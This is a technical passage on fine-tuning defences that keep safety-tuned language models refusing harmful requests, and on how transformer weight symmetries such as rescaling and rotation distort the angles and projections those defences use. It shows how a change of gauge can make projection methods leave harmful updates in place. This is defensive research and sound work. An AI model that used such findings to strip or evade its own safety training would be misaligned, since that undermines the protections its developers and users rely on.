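The entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines between the two sets of vectors. The measure is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the projection of each of the k₁ vectors onto the other subspace has an expected squared length of k₂/d. The expected total is k₁k₂/d, and dividing by the smaller of k₁ and k₂ gives a chance level of max(k₁, k₂)/d.

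All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. In the aligned models that Ponkshe and colleagues highlight, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. In the safety-tuned models, the useful and safety updates overlapped most, and much more than the harmful and safety updates did. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) is consistent with these results, since it finds that harmless fine-tuning gradually moves the weights towards directions associated with danger.

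The overlap was above chance, while the energy-kept ratios were no higher than for random subspaces. These results are compatible if the shared leading directions hold only a small part of the squared length and the rest is spread thinly over thousands of others. That would also help explain why the top alignment directions affect behaviour so strongly.

The high overlap between useful and harmful updates may come from their shared training procedure. Both start from the same aligned model and use the same optimizer and settings, whereas the alignment update comes from a developer's much longer training. Testing a second harmless dataset, such as poems, would help show how much of the overlap comes from the procedure.

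Mode subspace overlap also does not depend on which inputs an update responds to. If v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal, the updates u v₁ᵀ and u v₂ᵀ both write to the output direction u, so their overlap is 1. But they respond to orthogonal input directions, and their inner product is 0. The projector Pₖ has the same limitation, because it multiplies the update from the left and so restricts only the layer's outputs. To refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, a model has to respond differently to different inputs, so the input side is an obvious place to look for a separation.

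Ponkshe and colleagues separately examined activations, recording the model's internal state at the last generated token for one set of math prompts and two sets of harmful prompts, each with 5,000 prompts. The two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the math set. This is evidence against a distinct subspace for harmful prompts, but harmful and harmless prompts could still be easy to tell apart. For example, if harmful activations cluster at (0, 1) and harmless ones at (0, −1), they span the same line and their overlap is 1, but the sign of the second coordinate separates them.

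### Other metrics and curved sets

The experiments count only against linear safety subspaces derived from the leading singular vectors of an update, with leading and orthogonal directions defined using the Frobenius norm. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only linear subspaces. They don't test other metrics, although a different metric could change both the leading directions and the part of an update orthogonal to them.

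*GuardSpace*, a defence that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, in effect uses such a metric. It runs harmful prompts through the aligned model and collects the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. With C = XXᵀ, the squared change that an update ΔW makes to the layer's outputs on those prompts is

‖ΔW X‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. The Frobenius norm is the case C = I. With C in its place, an update counts as long if it acts on inputs that are common in harmful prompts, and has length zero if it acts only on inputs that never occur in them.

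Zhang and colleagues first decompose WC instead of W, freeze its strong components, and initialize the trainable LoRA matrices B and A from the weakest ones. They then insert a projector P onto the input directions where C is zero, so the layer computes (W′ + BAP)X, with W′ frozen. When X contains the layer's inputs from the harmful prompts, PX = 0, so the trainable part adds nothing, whatever values B and A take. If this holds in every layer that fine-tuning changes, the model's answers to those prompts can't change.

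The guarantee covers only the prompts used to compute C. Other harmful prompts benefit to the extent that they produce similar inputs to the layer. C also generally has no null directions once the prompts contain more tokens than the layer has input dimensions, so a practical version has to treat directions where C is small as null and accept small changes. Still, this method gives a clean linear separation that projections from the left can't find, and it needs no base model.

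A curved set is another possibility. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x, the settings that compute 6x form a hyperbola. At (2, 3), a small step along (2, −3) leaves the function almost unchanged, while at (4, 1.5) the step has to go along (8, −3). Each point has a clear division between steps that change the function and steps that barely do, but no single straight line gives that division everywhere. Springer and colleagues also use curvature to explain how fine-tuning reaches the sensitive directions.

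Some methods therefore recompute their subspace during training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does this for the reverse problem of adding safety without losing abilities. It estimates a small subspace from the gradients of general tasks, removes each safety gradient's component in that subspace, and re-estimates the subspace every K steps.

### What the measured gains say about entanglement

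Ponkshe and colleagues predict that projection defences are unlikely to reduce harm without a comparable loss of usefulness. Defenders of these methods can cite experiments by Yang and colleagues that used harmful examples from four different datasets. On average, AsFT lowered the harmful score from 17.80 to 6.70, while task accuracy fell from 83.95% to 83.58%. Defenders can also object that Ponkshe and colleagues tested projection alone, after full fine-tuning, whereas AsFT constrains LoRA updates during training, when the model can still learn the task another way.

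Across three tasks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhang and colleagues report an average harmful score of 2.40% for *GuardSpace* and 8.13% for AsFT. Accuracy is also higher with *GuardSpace*, at 69.75% compared with 67.87%. Much of the gap in harmful score comes from GSM8K, where *GuardSpace* scores 3.6% and AsFT scores 14.4%. Yang and colleagues give two figures for AsFT on this task, 14.4% and 3.2%, and *GuardSpace* would have no lead there if the lower one were used.

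These gains are good evidence that constraining fine-tuning can protect refusals with little downside, but weaker evidence that the alignment update spans a subspace specific to safety. AsFT may work mainly by keeping updates small, and *GuardSpace* doesn't use the alignment update at all.

Methods that protect abilities during safety training more directly challenge strong versions of the entanglement claim. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu et al., 2026) reports better safety than existing methods without losses in math, coding or instruction following, using 40% of a public safety dataset. If safety could only be learned through the directions that general abilities depend on, keeping safety training out of those directions should have made it fail. But a model with billions of weights has many directions outside any small subspace,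 so safety training may be able to avoid the shared ones even if ordinary training tends to use them.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) finds that safety gradients have low rank and that the gradient from a single refusal example closely resembles that from a whole batch. A single example's gradient has low rank partly automatically, because each layer's gradient is a sum of one rank-1 matrix per token. The resemblance is more informative and suggests that a few directions are enough to restore refusals, but it doesn't show whether useful training needs those same directions.

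A safety subspace may also exist but be hard to find from weight differences. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2026) builds one from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that ideally each stand for one concept. Assuming they do, the paper proves that this approach can recover the subspace with arbitrarily small error, while identifying it directly leaves an error that can't be removed. It reports safety rates of up to 99.6% after training 0.2% of the weights.

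Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions in activations can control refusals in a given model, but they object to treating such a direction as a stable, model-wide location for safety. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) makes a more limited claim. It derives one activation direction from the model's training history and reports that blocking movement along it cut harmfulness after fine-tuning from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. The paper explicitly doesn't claim that this is the unique safety direction.

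## Which changes to the weights leave a language model's behaviour unchanged?

Language models have the same kind of symmetries as the toy network f(x) = w₂w₁x. Most arise where one part of the model feeds directly into another, so a change to the second can undo a change to the first. Each takes only a line or two of algebra to check.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or word fragments) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 entries per token. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token separately. Each block takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input and adds its output to the stream.

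### Hidden units of the MLP

Llama's MLP has three matrices and computes

y = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) acts on each entry separately. The same formula can be written as a sum over the 11,008 hidden units:

y = Σᵢ downᵢ · SiLU(gateᵢ · x) · (upᵢ · x)

Here gateᵢ and upᵢ are the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up, and downᵢ is the i-th column of W_down.

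A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the hidden units can be stored in any order. With P for a matrix that reorders entries, the symmetry is

W_gate → P W_gate, W_up → P W_up, W_down → W_down Pᵀ

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent for an MLP without a gate. The 11,008 hidden neurons in each MLP layer of Llama-2-7B can be ordered in 11,008! ways, a number with almost 40,000 digits.

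Each hidden unit can also trade size between its up row and its down column:

upᵢ → c · upᵢ, downᵢ → downᵢ / c

The factor c cancels in the product, so it can be any nonzero number, positive or negative, and each unit can have its own. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists a version of this rescaling among the exact symmetries of transformers. That version uses one positive factor for the whole matrix and leaves the gate matrix unchanged.

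The rows of the gate matrix can't be rescaled this way because multiplying SiLU's input by a constant doesn't multiply its output by a fixed factor. When gateᵢ · x is 1, doubling gateᵢ changes SiLU's output from 0.731 to 1.762, which is 2.41 times as large. But when gateᵢ · x is −1, it changes the output from −0.269 to −0.238, which is 0.89 times as large. No single factor in the down column can cancel both changes. Older networks often use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so dividing the outgoing weights by that factor leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

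Rotating hidden units into one another changes the model's behaviour, and *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) gives two reasons. SiLU acts on each entry separately, so rotating before it gives a different result from rotating after it. The same is true of the entry-by-entry product.

### Values, outputs and the order of heads

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. For each token m, a head computes how much to take from each token n up to and including m. If p_mn is that share, the head's output is

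o_m = Σₙ p_mn W_O W_V xₙ

The value matrix W_V compresses the 4,096 numbers in xₙ to 128, and the head's part of the output matrix, W_O, expands them to 4,096 again. Any invertible 128 by 128 matrix M can go between the two:

W_V → M W_V, W_O → W_O M⁻¹

Multiplying W_V by M and W_O by M⁻¹ leaves their product unchanged, because W_O M⁻¹ M W_V = W_O W_V. The shares p_mn don't interfere, because they are single numbers that multiply whole vectors. Van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *FPTQuant* that this works in all standard attention layers and that each head can have its own M. M has 128² = 16,384 entries, which can all vary independently as long as M stays invertible.

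The attention block adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter either. Permuting the heads leaves the block's output unchanged as long as each head's query, key, value and output weights move together, as Zhao and colleagues describe.

### Queries and keys

The shares p_mn come from scores. A head computes a query W_Q x_m for the token that is looking for information and a key W_K xₙ for each token that might supply it. In the original transformer, the score is their inner product (up to a constant):

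s_mn = (W_Q x_m)ᵀ (W_K xₙ) = x_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xₙ

Softmax, a function that makes numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1, turns the scores into shares. Since only the product W_Qᵀ W_K matters, any invertible matrix can go here too:

W_Q → M W_Q, W_K → M⁻ᵀ W_K

The new product is W_Qᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ W_K, and the two middle factors cancel.

Llama and most other current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which removes most of this freedom. RoPE arranges the 128 entries of each query and key in 64 pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed. With Rₙ for the rotation at position n, the score becomes

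s_mn = (R_m W_Q x_m)ᵀ (Rₙ W_K xₙ) = x_mᵀ W_Qᵀ Rₙ₋ₘ W_K xₙ

A rotation now stands between the two matrices, so M cancels only if

Mᵀ Rₙ₋ₘ M⁻ᵀ = Rₙ₋ₘ for every distance n − m

In other words, Mᵀ has to commute with all the rotations, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. It can't mix pairs that rotate at different speeds. Within a pair, the only invertible matrices that commute with rotations are other rotations, possibly combined with a change of size. Each pair j therefore has just two freedoms, an angle αⱼ and a scale ρⱼ. With T(αⱼ) for the rotation by αⱼ, the allowed changes are

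qⱼ → ρⱼ T(αⱼ) qⱼ, kⱼ → ρⱼ⁻¹ T(αⱼ) kⱼ

For example, q = (1, 0) and k = (1, 1) have a score of 1. If the key's token is far enough away for RoPE to turn k by 90 degrees to (−1, 1), the score is −1. Doubling the first entry of q and halving the first entry of k keeps the score at 1 without RoPE, but turning the new key (0.5, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 0.5), and the score changes from −1 to −2. Rotating both original vectors by the same angle, doubling all of q and halving all of k would leave both scores unchanged.

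Reflections aren't allowed, because they reverse the direction in which a pair turns. *FPTQuant* appears to permit them in its theorem statement but excludes them in an appendix. *Influence-Inspired Spectral Rotations for Extreme Low-Bit LLM Quantization* (2026) also rules them out. So flipping the signs of both entries in a pair is allowed, because that is a rotation by 180 degrees, but flipping the sign of only one is not.

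RoPE thus reduces the freedom between queries and keys from 16,384 dimensions per head to 128. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, apart from exceptional cases such as matrices without full rank, two attention layers with RoPE that compute the same function differ only by these scaled rotations, the value-output maps and the order of the heads.

That theorem covers a single attention layer. Tran and colleagues know of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep network, but *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) cites work by Wang and Wang as a complete characterization for standard transformers, including those with RoPE. It is therefore safest to treat a count based on the known symmetries as a lower bound.

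### Shared keys and other variants

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. A change to the shared key has to be undone in every query that uses it, so the whole group must use the same M. Likewise, a change to the shared value head has to be undone in the output weights of every query head in the group. Query heads can change places within a group, as can whole groups, but a query head can't move to another group on its own.

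Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates the effect of sharing key heads among query heads in Llama-2-70B, which has 64 query heads and eight key heads in each layer. Without RoPE, sharing reduces the degrees of freedom for changing the query and key weights without changing the model's behaviour from 1,048,576 to 131,072 per layer. RoPE reduces them to 8 × 128 = 1,024. The smaller Llama-2-7B has a separate key and value head for every query head.

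Two other design choices in the models from the safety studies and their successors affect which weight changes preserve behaviour. Some models, including Qwen-2.5, add a constant vector, or bias, to each query, key and value. Any matrix M applied to the weights must then also be applied to the bias, since M(Wx + b) = MWx + Mb. Other models normalize queries and keys before applying RoPE. Van Breugel and colleagues note that if this normalization has its own adjustable gains, the pairwise rotations no longer leave behaviour unchanged.

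### Normalization gains and the residual stream

Before each block, Llama divides the residual stream by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by an adjustable gain:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / rms(x)

The next matrix multiplies the i-th entry of the result by its i-th column, so the gain and the column can trade size:

γᵢ → cᵢ γᵢ, column i of W → (column i of W) / cᵢ

*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes this symmetry for a gain followed by a single matrix. In Llama, every matrix that takes the normalized stream as input has to compensate for a change in the gain. These are the query, key and value matrices in an attention block and the gate and up matrices in an MLP. Although the rows of the gate matrix can't change size, its columns can, because the gain cancels the change before it reaches SiLU.

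The largest single symmetry in the model rotates the residual stream itself. If R is a rotation of the 4,096-dimensional space, then x and Rx have the same length, and so

Rx / rms(Rx) = R (x / rms(x))

The rotation passes through the normalization, as long as there are no gains. One can then rotate everything that writes to the stream and undo the rotation in everything that reads from it:

- each token's starting vector e → Re
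- W_O → R W_O and W_down → R W_down
- W → W Rᵀ for the query, key, value, gate and up matrices
- W_out → W_out Rᵀ, where W_out is the final matrix that scores possible next tokens

*DartQuant* (2025) gives the same assignment for the matrices inside the blocks. All layers need the same R because they all add to the same residual stream.

Gains of different sizes break the rotation symmetry. With γ = (1, 2), applying the gains to (1, 0) and then rotating by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), but rotating first gives (0, 2). Choosing cᵢ = 1/γᵢ in the previous symmetry fixes this by moving the gains into the following matrices, which leaves every gain equal to 1. *LIRQuant* (2026) does this for Llama models before rotating them. Models such as Pythia use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average entry. Before rotating these models, *RoSTE* (2025) also moves the subtraction into the preceding matrices.

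Adding the same vector to every row of W_out also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This shifts the scores of all possible next tokens by the same amount, which doesn't affect the probabilities that the final softmax computes from them.

### The two factors of LoRA

LoRA's two thin matrices, whose product BA is the update ΔW, have a symmetry of their own. For an update of rank r and any invertible r by r matrix M,

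B → B M, A → M⁻¹ A

leaves ΔW unchanged. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, list this symmetry for matrix factorization in general. At rank 8 it has 64 dimensions for every matrix that LoRA modifies.

This symmetry does not affect methods that use only the product ΔW, which is the same for every choice of M. AsFT and *Safe LoRA* both project ΔW. But a study that measured lengths or angles in B or A alone would get different results for the same update, depending on M.

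### How many freedoms does Llama-2-7B have?

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads of width 128 and 11,008 hidden units. It has 65 normalizations, two in each layer and one at the end. The table adds up the continuous freedoms, which are the independent directions in which one can move the weights smoothly without changing the model's probabilities.

| Symmetry | Calculation | Continuous freedoms | Preserves Euclidean lengths? |
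|---|---|---|---|
| Order of hidden units and heads | discrete | 0 | yes |
| Scaling between up and down matrices | 32 × 11,008 | 352,256 | only sign flips |
| Maps between value and output matrices | 32 × 32 × 128² | 16,777,216 | only rotations and reflections |
| Scaled rotations of queries and keys | 32 × 32 × 128 | 131,072 | only if every scale is 1 |
| Scaling of normalization gains | 65 × 4,096 | 266,240 | only sign flips |
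| Rotation of the residual stream | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 | 8,386,560 | yes, once the gains are 1 |
| Shift of the final scores | 4,096 | 4,096 | yes, for differences between checkpoints |

The total is about 25.9 million, or 0.4% of the model's 6.7 billion weights. Almost all of it comes from the value-output maps and the rotation of the residual stream. Without RoPE, the queries and keys would contribute another 16.8 million.

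The symmetries can move the model a long way in weight space despite the small percentage. A single degree of freedom can change many weights at once. For example, rotating the residual stream alters nearly every entry of every large matrix. The scalings have no upper limit, so they can move a checkpoint arbitrarily far from where it started.

### Which symmetries preserve lengths?

Permutations, sign flips and rotations are all orthogonal matrices, which means that MᵀM = I. That is why they preserve the inner product of two weight changes Δ₁ and Δ₂:

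⟨MΔ₁, MΔ₂⟩ = tr(Δ₁ᵀ Mᵀ M Δ₂) = tr(Δ₁ᵀ Δ₂) = ⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩

This requires every checkpoint in the comparison to undergo the same transformation.

Rescaling can change the length of the weights without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a hidden unit's up row and down column both have length 1, so their squared lengths add up to 2. Multiplying the row by 10 and dividing the column by 10 changes the lengths to 10 and 0.1 and the sum to 100.01, but the unit computes exactly what it did before. Shirodkar notes more generally that the Euclidean metric is not invariant under such rescalings. Bento and Seabra conclude that weight decay, a common penalty on the squared length of the weights, is unchanged by orthogonal maps but not by general invertible maps.

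The value-output maps include changes that preserve Euclidean lengths and changes that don't. Any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection combined with a stretch along perpendicular axes. For a 128 by 128 matrix, the rotation accounts for 8,128 dimensions and the stretch for 8,256. Across the whole model, about 16.8 million of the continuous degrees of freedom preserve lengths and about 9.1 million don't.

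### Engineers already use these symmetries

Symmetries are useful in quantization, which makes a model smaller and faster by storing its numbers with fewer bits. A simple version rounds every number to an evenly spaced grid. The grid has to be wide enough for the largest number, so one outlier makes all the others less precise. Rotating the vector (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (5.7, 5.7), which has the same length but a smaller maximum, so the same number of bits allows a finer grid. Models that are equivalent at full precision can therefore differ greatly in quality after quantization.

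*SpinQuant* (2024) learns which rotations work best. It merges two rotations into the weights, one of the residual stream and one between the value and output matrices, without changing what the full-precision network computes. It can also rotate the hidden units just before the down matrix, but the model has to apply that rotation each time it runs. *DartQuant* explains that this rotation can't be merged into the up and gate matrices because of the gate.

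Bento and Seabra tested learned rotations on Llama-2-7B. At full precision, perplexity was 4.08 both with the rotations and in a control model that had the same extra training without them. With four-bit weights, it was 5.45 with the rotations and 13.22 in the control. These figures come from a single passage of 2,048 tokens, and the rotations didn't improve average accuracy on five reasoning tests when the activations were also quantized. The benefit for quantization is therefore uncertain, but the perplexities match at full precision, as expected if the rotations leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

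*FPTQuant* uses nearly all of these changes: scaled rotations of queries and keys, invertible maps between values and outputs, scalings between the up and down matrices, and a rotation of the residual stream. They let the model use four-bit numbers and run up to 3.9 times as fast as at full precision, with the help of some operations that run alongside it.

Even the small group of transformations that RoPE leaves for queries and keys can be useful. *Influence-Inspired Spectral Rotations* added pairwise rotations to another method with two-bit weights, and perplexity fell in three of four models, including from 28.16 to 21.84 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It rose from 45.11 to 61.37 in the smallest model, SmolLM-135M. Bento and Seabra skipped this group because they thought it had too few parameters to suppress outliers.

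Before any rounding, a chat model prepared in this way gives the same answers as the original. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones would still give a large vector in weight space, even though the model's safety has not changed.

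## What do these changes do to angles and projections?

Subtracting one checkpoint from another isolates the effect of training only if both use the same gauge, which is the choice of one weight setting among the many that compute the same function. Applying the same symmetry to the base, aligned and harmful checkpoints changes their differences in a simple way, and some symmetries preserve every angle between those differences. If a symmetry is applied to only one checkpoint, any difference involving that checkpoint combines the effect of training with the effect of the symmetry, which can be far larger.

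### One symmetry for every checkpoint

Nearly all the symmetries of Llama-2-7B multiply the weights by a fixed matrix. If M is that matrix, acting on the list of all the model's weights, each checkpoint θ becomes Mθ and the alignment direction becomes

Mθₐ − Mθ₀ = M(θₐ − θ₀) = Ma

Likewise, h becomes Mh. The shift of the final scores works differently, but it adds the same vector to every checkpoint and so drops out of the differences. The cosine between the new directions is

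cos(Ma, Mh) = aᵀMᵀMh / √(aᵀMᵀMa · hᵀMᵀMh)

Permutations, sign flips and rotations preserve inner products, so they also preserve this cosine. Rescalings and stretches generally change it.

The formula also shows that measuring the transformed checkpoints with the ordinary inner product gives the same result as measuring the original ones with the metric G = MᵀM. Choosing a gauge therefore implicitly chooses a metric. Kristiadi and colleagues' rule for changes of coordinates would restore the old angle by measuring the new checkpoints with the metric M⁻ᵀM⁻¹. But applying that rule requires knowing M, which a checkpoint file doesn't record.

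Relations that don't involve angles or lengths are more likely to survive these transformations. If h is twice a, it is still twice a after any of them. The rank of a layer's update stays the same, and if the update's columns lie in the column space of V, the layer's part of the alignment direction, they still do afterward. But the transformations change how an update outside that space splits into a part along it and a part at right angles to it.

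### A model with two weights

For example, a model could output u times w and start from (u, w) = (1, 1). Safety training adds a = (0.2, 0.1), and harmful fine-tuning then adds h = (0.1, −0.2). The three checkpoints are (1, 1), (1.2, 1.1) and (1.3, 0.9), and their outputs are 1, 1.32 and 1.17. The two updates are orthogonal because 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.

Doubling u and halving w in all three checkpoints leaves the outputs at 1, 1.32 and 1.17 but changes the updates to (0.4, 0.05) and (0.2, −0.1). Their inner product is 0.08 − 0.005 = 0.075 and their lengths are about 0.403 and 0.224, so the cosine is 0.83. Halving u and doubling w instead gives −0.83.

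For a general factor c that multiplies u and divides w, the cosine is

(c² − 1/c²) / √(c⁴ + 1/c⁴ + 4.25)

The cosine runs from −1 to 1 as c goes from very small to very large, so it can take any value in between. Even a 10% rescaling moves it from 0 to 0.15.

AsFT penalizes the squared length of the part of an update that is orthogonal to the alignment direction. In the original weights, all of h is orthogonal to that direction, so this squared length is 0.05. After u doubles and w halves, it falls to 0.05 × (1 − 0.83²), or about 0.015. With the same λ, AsFT then penalizes the same change in behaviour less than a third as much.

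A method that projects the update also ends up with a different model. Suppose a defender keeps only the part of h along a and adds it to the aligned checkpoint, as *Safe LoRA* does with its layer-by-layer projection:

| Change to all three checkpoints | Cosine of a and h | Squared length of h orthogonal to a | Output after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05 | 1.32 |
| u doubled, w halved | 0.83 | 0.015 | 1.48 |
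| u halved, w doubled | −0.83 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

In the original weights, the repair restores the aligned model's output of 1.32 exactly. In the other two gauges, it either overshoots that value or falls below the output of the harmful model it was meant to fix. All three defenders started from models with identical behaviour and followed the same procedure.

### Layer scores and singular subspaces

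*Safe LoRA* scores each layer by the cosine between ΔW and CΔW, then projects the layers with the lowest scores. Applying an invertible map M to a value matrix V changes V to MV and ΔW to MΔW.

If M just doubles everything, the score stays the same, so the method selects the same layers. But the fast operator VVᵀ/‖V‖_F doubles, so the method keeps twice as large a share of each projected update. AsFT's penalty on the value matrices roughly quadruples, because the same change in behaviour needs an update twice as long.

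An uneven stretch changes the scores too. Suppose a value matrix has one input and two outputs, with V the column (0.2, 0.1) and ΔW the column (0.1, −0.2). Projecting onto V removes the whole update. If M doubles the first output and halves the second, the score becomes 0.83, by the same arithmetic as in the two-weight model. With a threshold of 0.5, *Safe LoRA* would delete the update before the stretch but leave it unchanged after. Each attention head can have its own M, so the ranking of layers can also change, and with it the seven layers that the method would project in its summarization experiment.

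Subspaces made of leading singular vectors are just as sensitive. Suppose the alignment update to a small value matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so its leading output direction is (1, 0). If M halves the first output and doubles the second, the entries become 1 and 2 and the leading direction becomes (0, 1). A projector onto the leading direction now keeps the second output instead of the first. For a later update that writes only to the first output, the energy-kept ratio of Ponkshe and colleagues falls from 1 to 0.

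Applying the same rotation to every checkpoint does not change the scores, energy-kept ratios or subspace overlaps, because the singular values stay the same and the singular vectors rotate with the updates.

Ponkshe and colleagues measured the behaviour of the models they edited, and those measurements hold in any gauge. But "the top quarter of the alignment directions" refers to a different set of directions in each gauge, so their finding that these directions have unusually large effects is about the gauge in which Meta and Alibaba released the models.

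### How far can the angle move in a large model?

The two-weight model exaggerates the effect of an ordinary rescaling. In a model with billions of weights, the inner product of a and h is a sum of billions of small positive and negative terms. A moderate rescaling spread over many hidden units changes the size of each term, but if the two updates are unrelated, the terms still nearly cancel, so most gauges would give a cosine close to zero.

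A targeted rescaling can change the cosine much more. Suppose someone multiplies one hidden unit's up row by c and divides its down column by c in all three checkpoints. As c grows, the changes to that row make up a growing share of both a and h, and the cosine for the whole model approaches the cosine for that one row of 4,096 weights. Llama-2-7B has 352,256 such rows to choose from. Even if a and h were independent noise, the largest cosine for any row would be about 0.07, more than a hundred times the 0.00063 that Yang and colleagues reported for the harmful updates.

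If training changed all weights by similar amounts, then with c = 8,192 the chosen row would account for about 98% of each update's squared length. Because 8,192 is a power of two, multiplying by it changes only the exponents of the stored numbers. The model's outputs would therefore be bit-for-bit identical, provided no number leaves the format's range.

The maps between value and output matrices allow even larger cosines, because they can stretch any combination of a head's 128 value rows. For independent noise, random matrix theory predicts cosines from about −0.25 to about 0.25 within a single head, depending on the combination.

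No developer would choose such a gauge by accident. The calculation still matters for small cosines, because the argument for AsFT depends on whether 0.00063 is above or below the chance level. Rescaling changes both that cosine and the chance level, which depends on how many weights effectively contribute to the sum. Near-orthogonality is therefore common across gauges but provides little information, and which of two tiny cosines is larger could depend on the gauge.

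### Different symmetries for different checkpoints

If only one of the two checkpoints in a subtraction changes gauge, the difference is no longer Ma for any useful M. Gong and Xu (2026) prove this in a paper on model merging, which combines several trained models into one. They take two identical checkpoints, whose difference is zero. Applying the same linear symmetry g to both keeps the difference at zero. Applying g to only one gives θ − gθ, which is generally not zero, and no linear map M can turn zero into a nonzero vector.

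In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both output 1, but the vector between them, (1, −0.5), is five times as long as the safety update. Their midpoint, (1.5, 0.75), outputs 1.125, so averaging two models that behave identically can produce one that behaves differently.

The angle between a and h depends heavily on which checkpoint changes. In each row below, u has doubled and w has halved in one checkpoint only, and the three outputs are still 1, 1.32 and 1.17:

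| Rescaled checkpoint | a | h | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.2) | 0 |
| Base | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.89 |
| Aligned | (1.4, −0.45) | (−1.1, 0.35) | −1.00 |
| Harmful | (0.2, 0.1) | (1.4, −0.65) | 0.62 |

Rescaling the aligned checkpoint makes a and h point in almost exactly opposite directions, because a now leads to a distant point and h leads back from it. In Llama-2-7B, randomly reordering the aligned model's hidden units would have the same effect without any rescaling. A typical weight in that model is around 0.02 in size, so the reordering would change each MLP weight by about 0.028. If safety training changed each weight by about 0.001, the change from reordering would be much larger, and the cosine between a and h would be very close to −1.

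Task arithmetic fails in the same way. Subtracting the safety update from the original base model gives (0.8, 0.9), and the output is 0.72. If someone computes the update from the rescaled aligned checkpoint instead, the subtraction gives (−0.4, 1.45), and the output is −0.58.

Preparing a model for quantization can cause this without any intent to deceive. If safety training changed the normalization gains, folding them into the next matrices multiplies the base and aligned weights by different numbers. If a tool then learns a separate rotation for each model, the two sets of weights move much further apart. Subtracting the original base model's weights from those of a chat model prepared this way gives a difference that comes mostly from the rotation.

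#### Identical networks with different singular vectors

*VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2026) gives a small example from research on forgetting. An earlier test compares the leading singular vectors of a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. It counts new vectors that match none of the old ones as "intruder dimensions", a sign that the model may have lost knowledge. The example network has two hidden units with input weights (1, 2) and (3, 4) and output weights 5 and 6. Swapping the units doesn't change the function the network computes, whatever the activation function. But the closest pair of left singular vectors from the old and new first layers has a cosine of only 0.74, so the test would register a change.

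Wang and colleagues replace it with a definition based on the subspace that the singular vectors span, and state that permutations don't affect the new one. This holds in general only if both checkpoints undergo the same permutation. Suppose the first of two hidden units has input weights (1, 2) and the second has (0, 0). The first layer's columns all lie along the first axis. Swapping the units in only the fine-tuned copy moves its columns to the second axis, which is orthogonal to the first. Under the new definition, that copy has an intruder dimension, even though it behaves exactly as before.

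#### Averaging the factors of LoRA updates

Averaging the factors of several LoRA updates separately can ruin the merged update, because only the product BA affects the model and different factors can give the same product. For example, if each factor is a single number, (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both have the product 6, but their factors average to 0 and 0, so the merged update is zero. The sign flip preserves all lengths, but it causes the factors to cancel because it applies to only one of the updates.

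Gong and Xu measured the problem on these small add-on updates, called adapters. They took five groups of eight trained rank-4 adapters for an image classifier and rewrote each adapter's factors in equivalent ways, 300 times in all. The rewrites never changed an individual adapter's predictions, but after factor-by-factor averaging, the merged model's predictions differed between equivalent versions on up to 58% of the test images. The merged model's predictions stayed the same every time when Gong and Xu either brought all the factors into a common gauge before averaging them or merged the full products BA and then compressed the result.

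These adapters sat on a single layer of features from a small image network, so the 58% can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a language model. But the algebra is the same there, and it applies whenever someone merges safety adapters by averaging their factors.

In a second experiment, Gong and Xu made four copies of one digit classifier by reordering its hidden units, then corrupted one of the maps that match the units up again. Merging the copies with a method that aligns each one to a reference reduced accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, even though all four networks were functionally identical. A method that required all the maps to be consistent with each other lost no accuracy. In 120 collections of ordinary checkpoints, however, the inconsistency between such maps did not predict how well merging would work. A mismatch of gauges alone can spoil a merge, but it may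 not be the usual reason that merges fail.

### The dispute over flat minima

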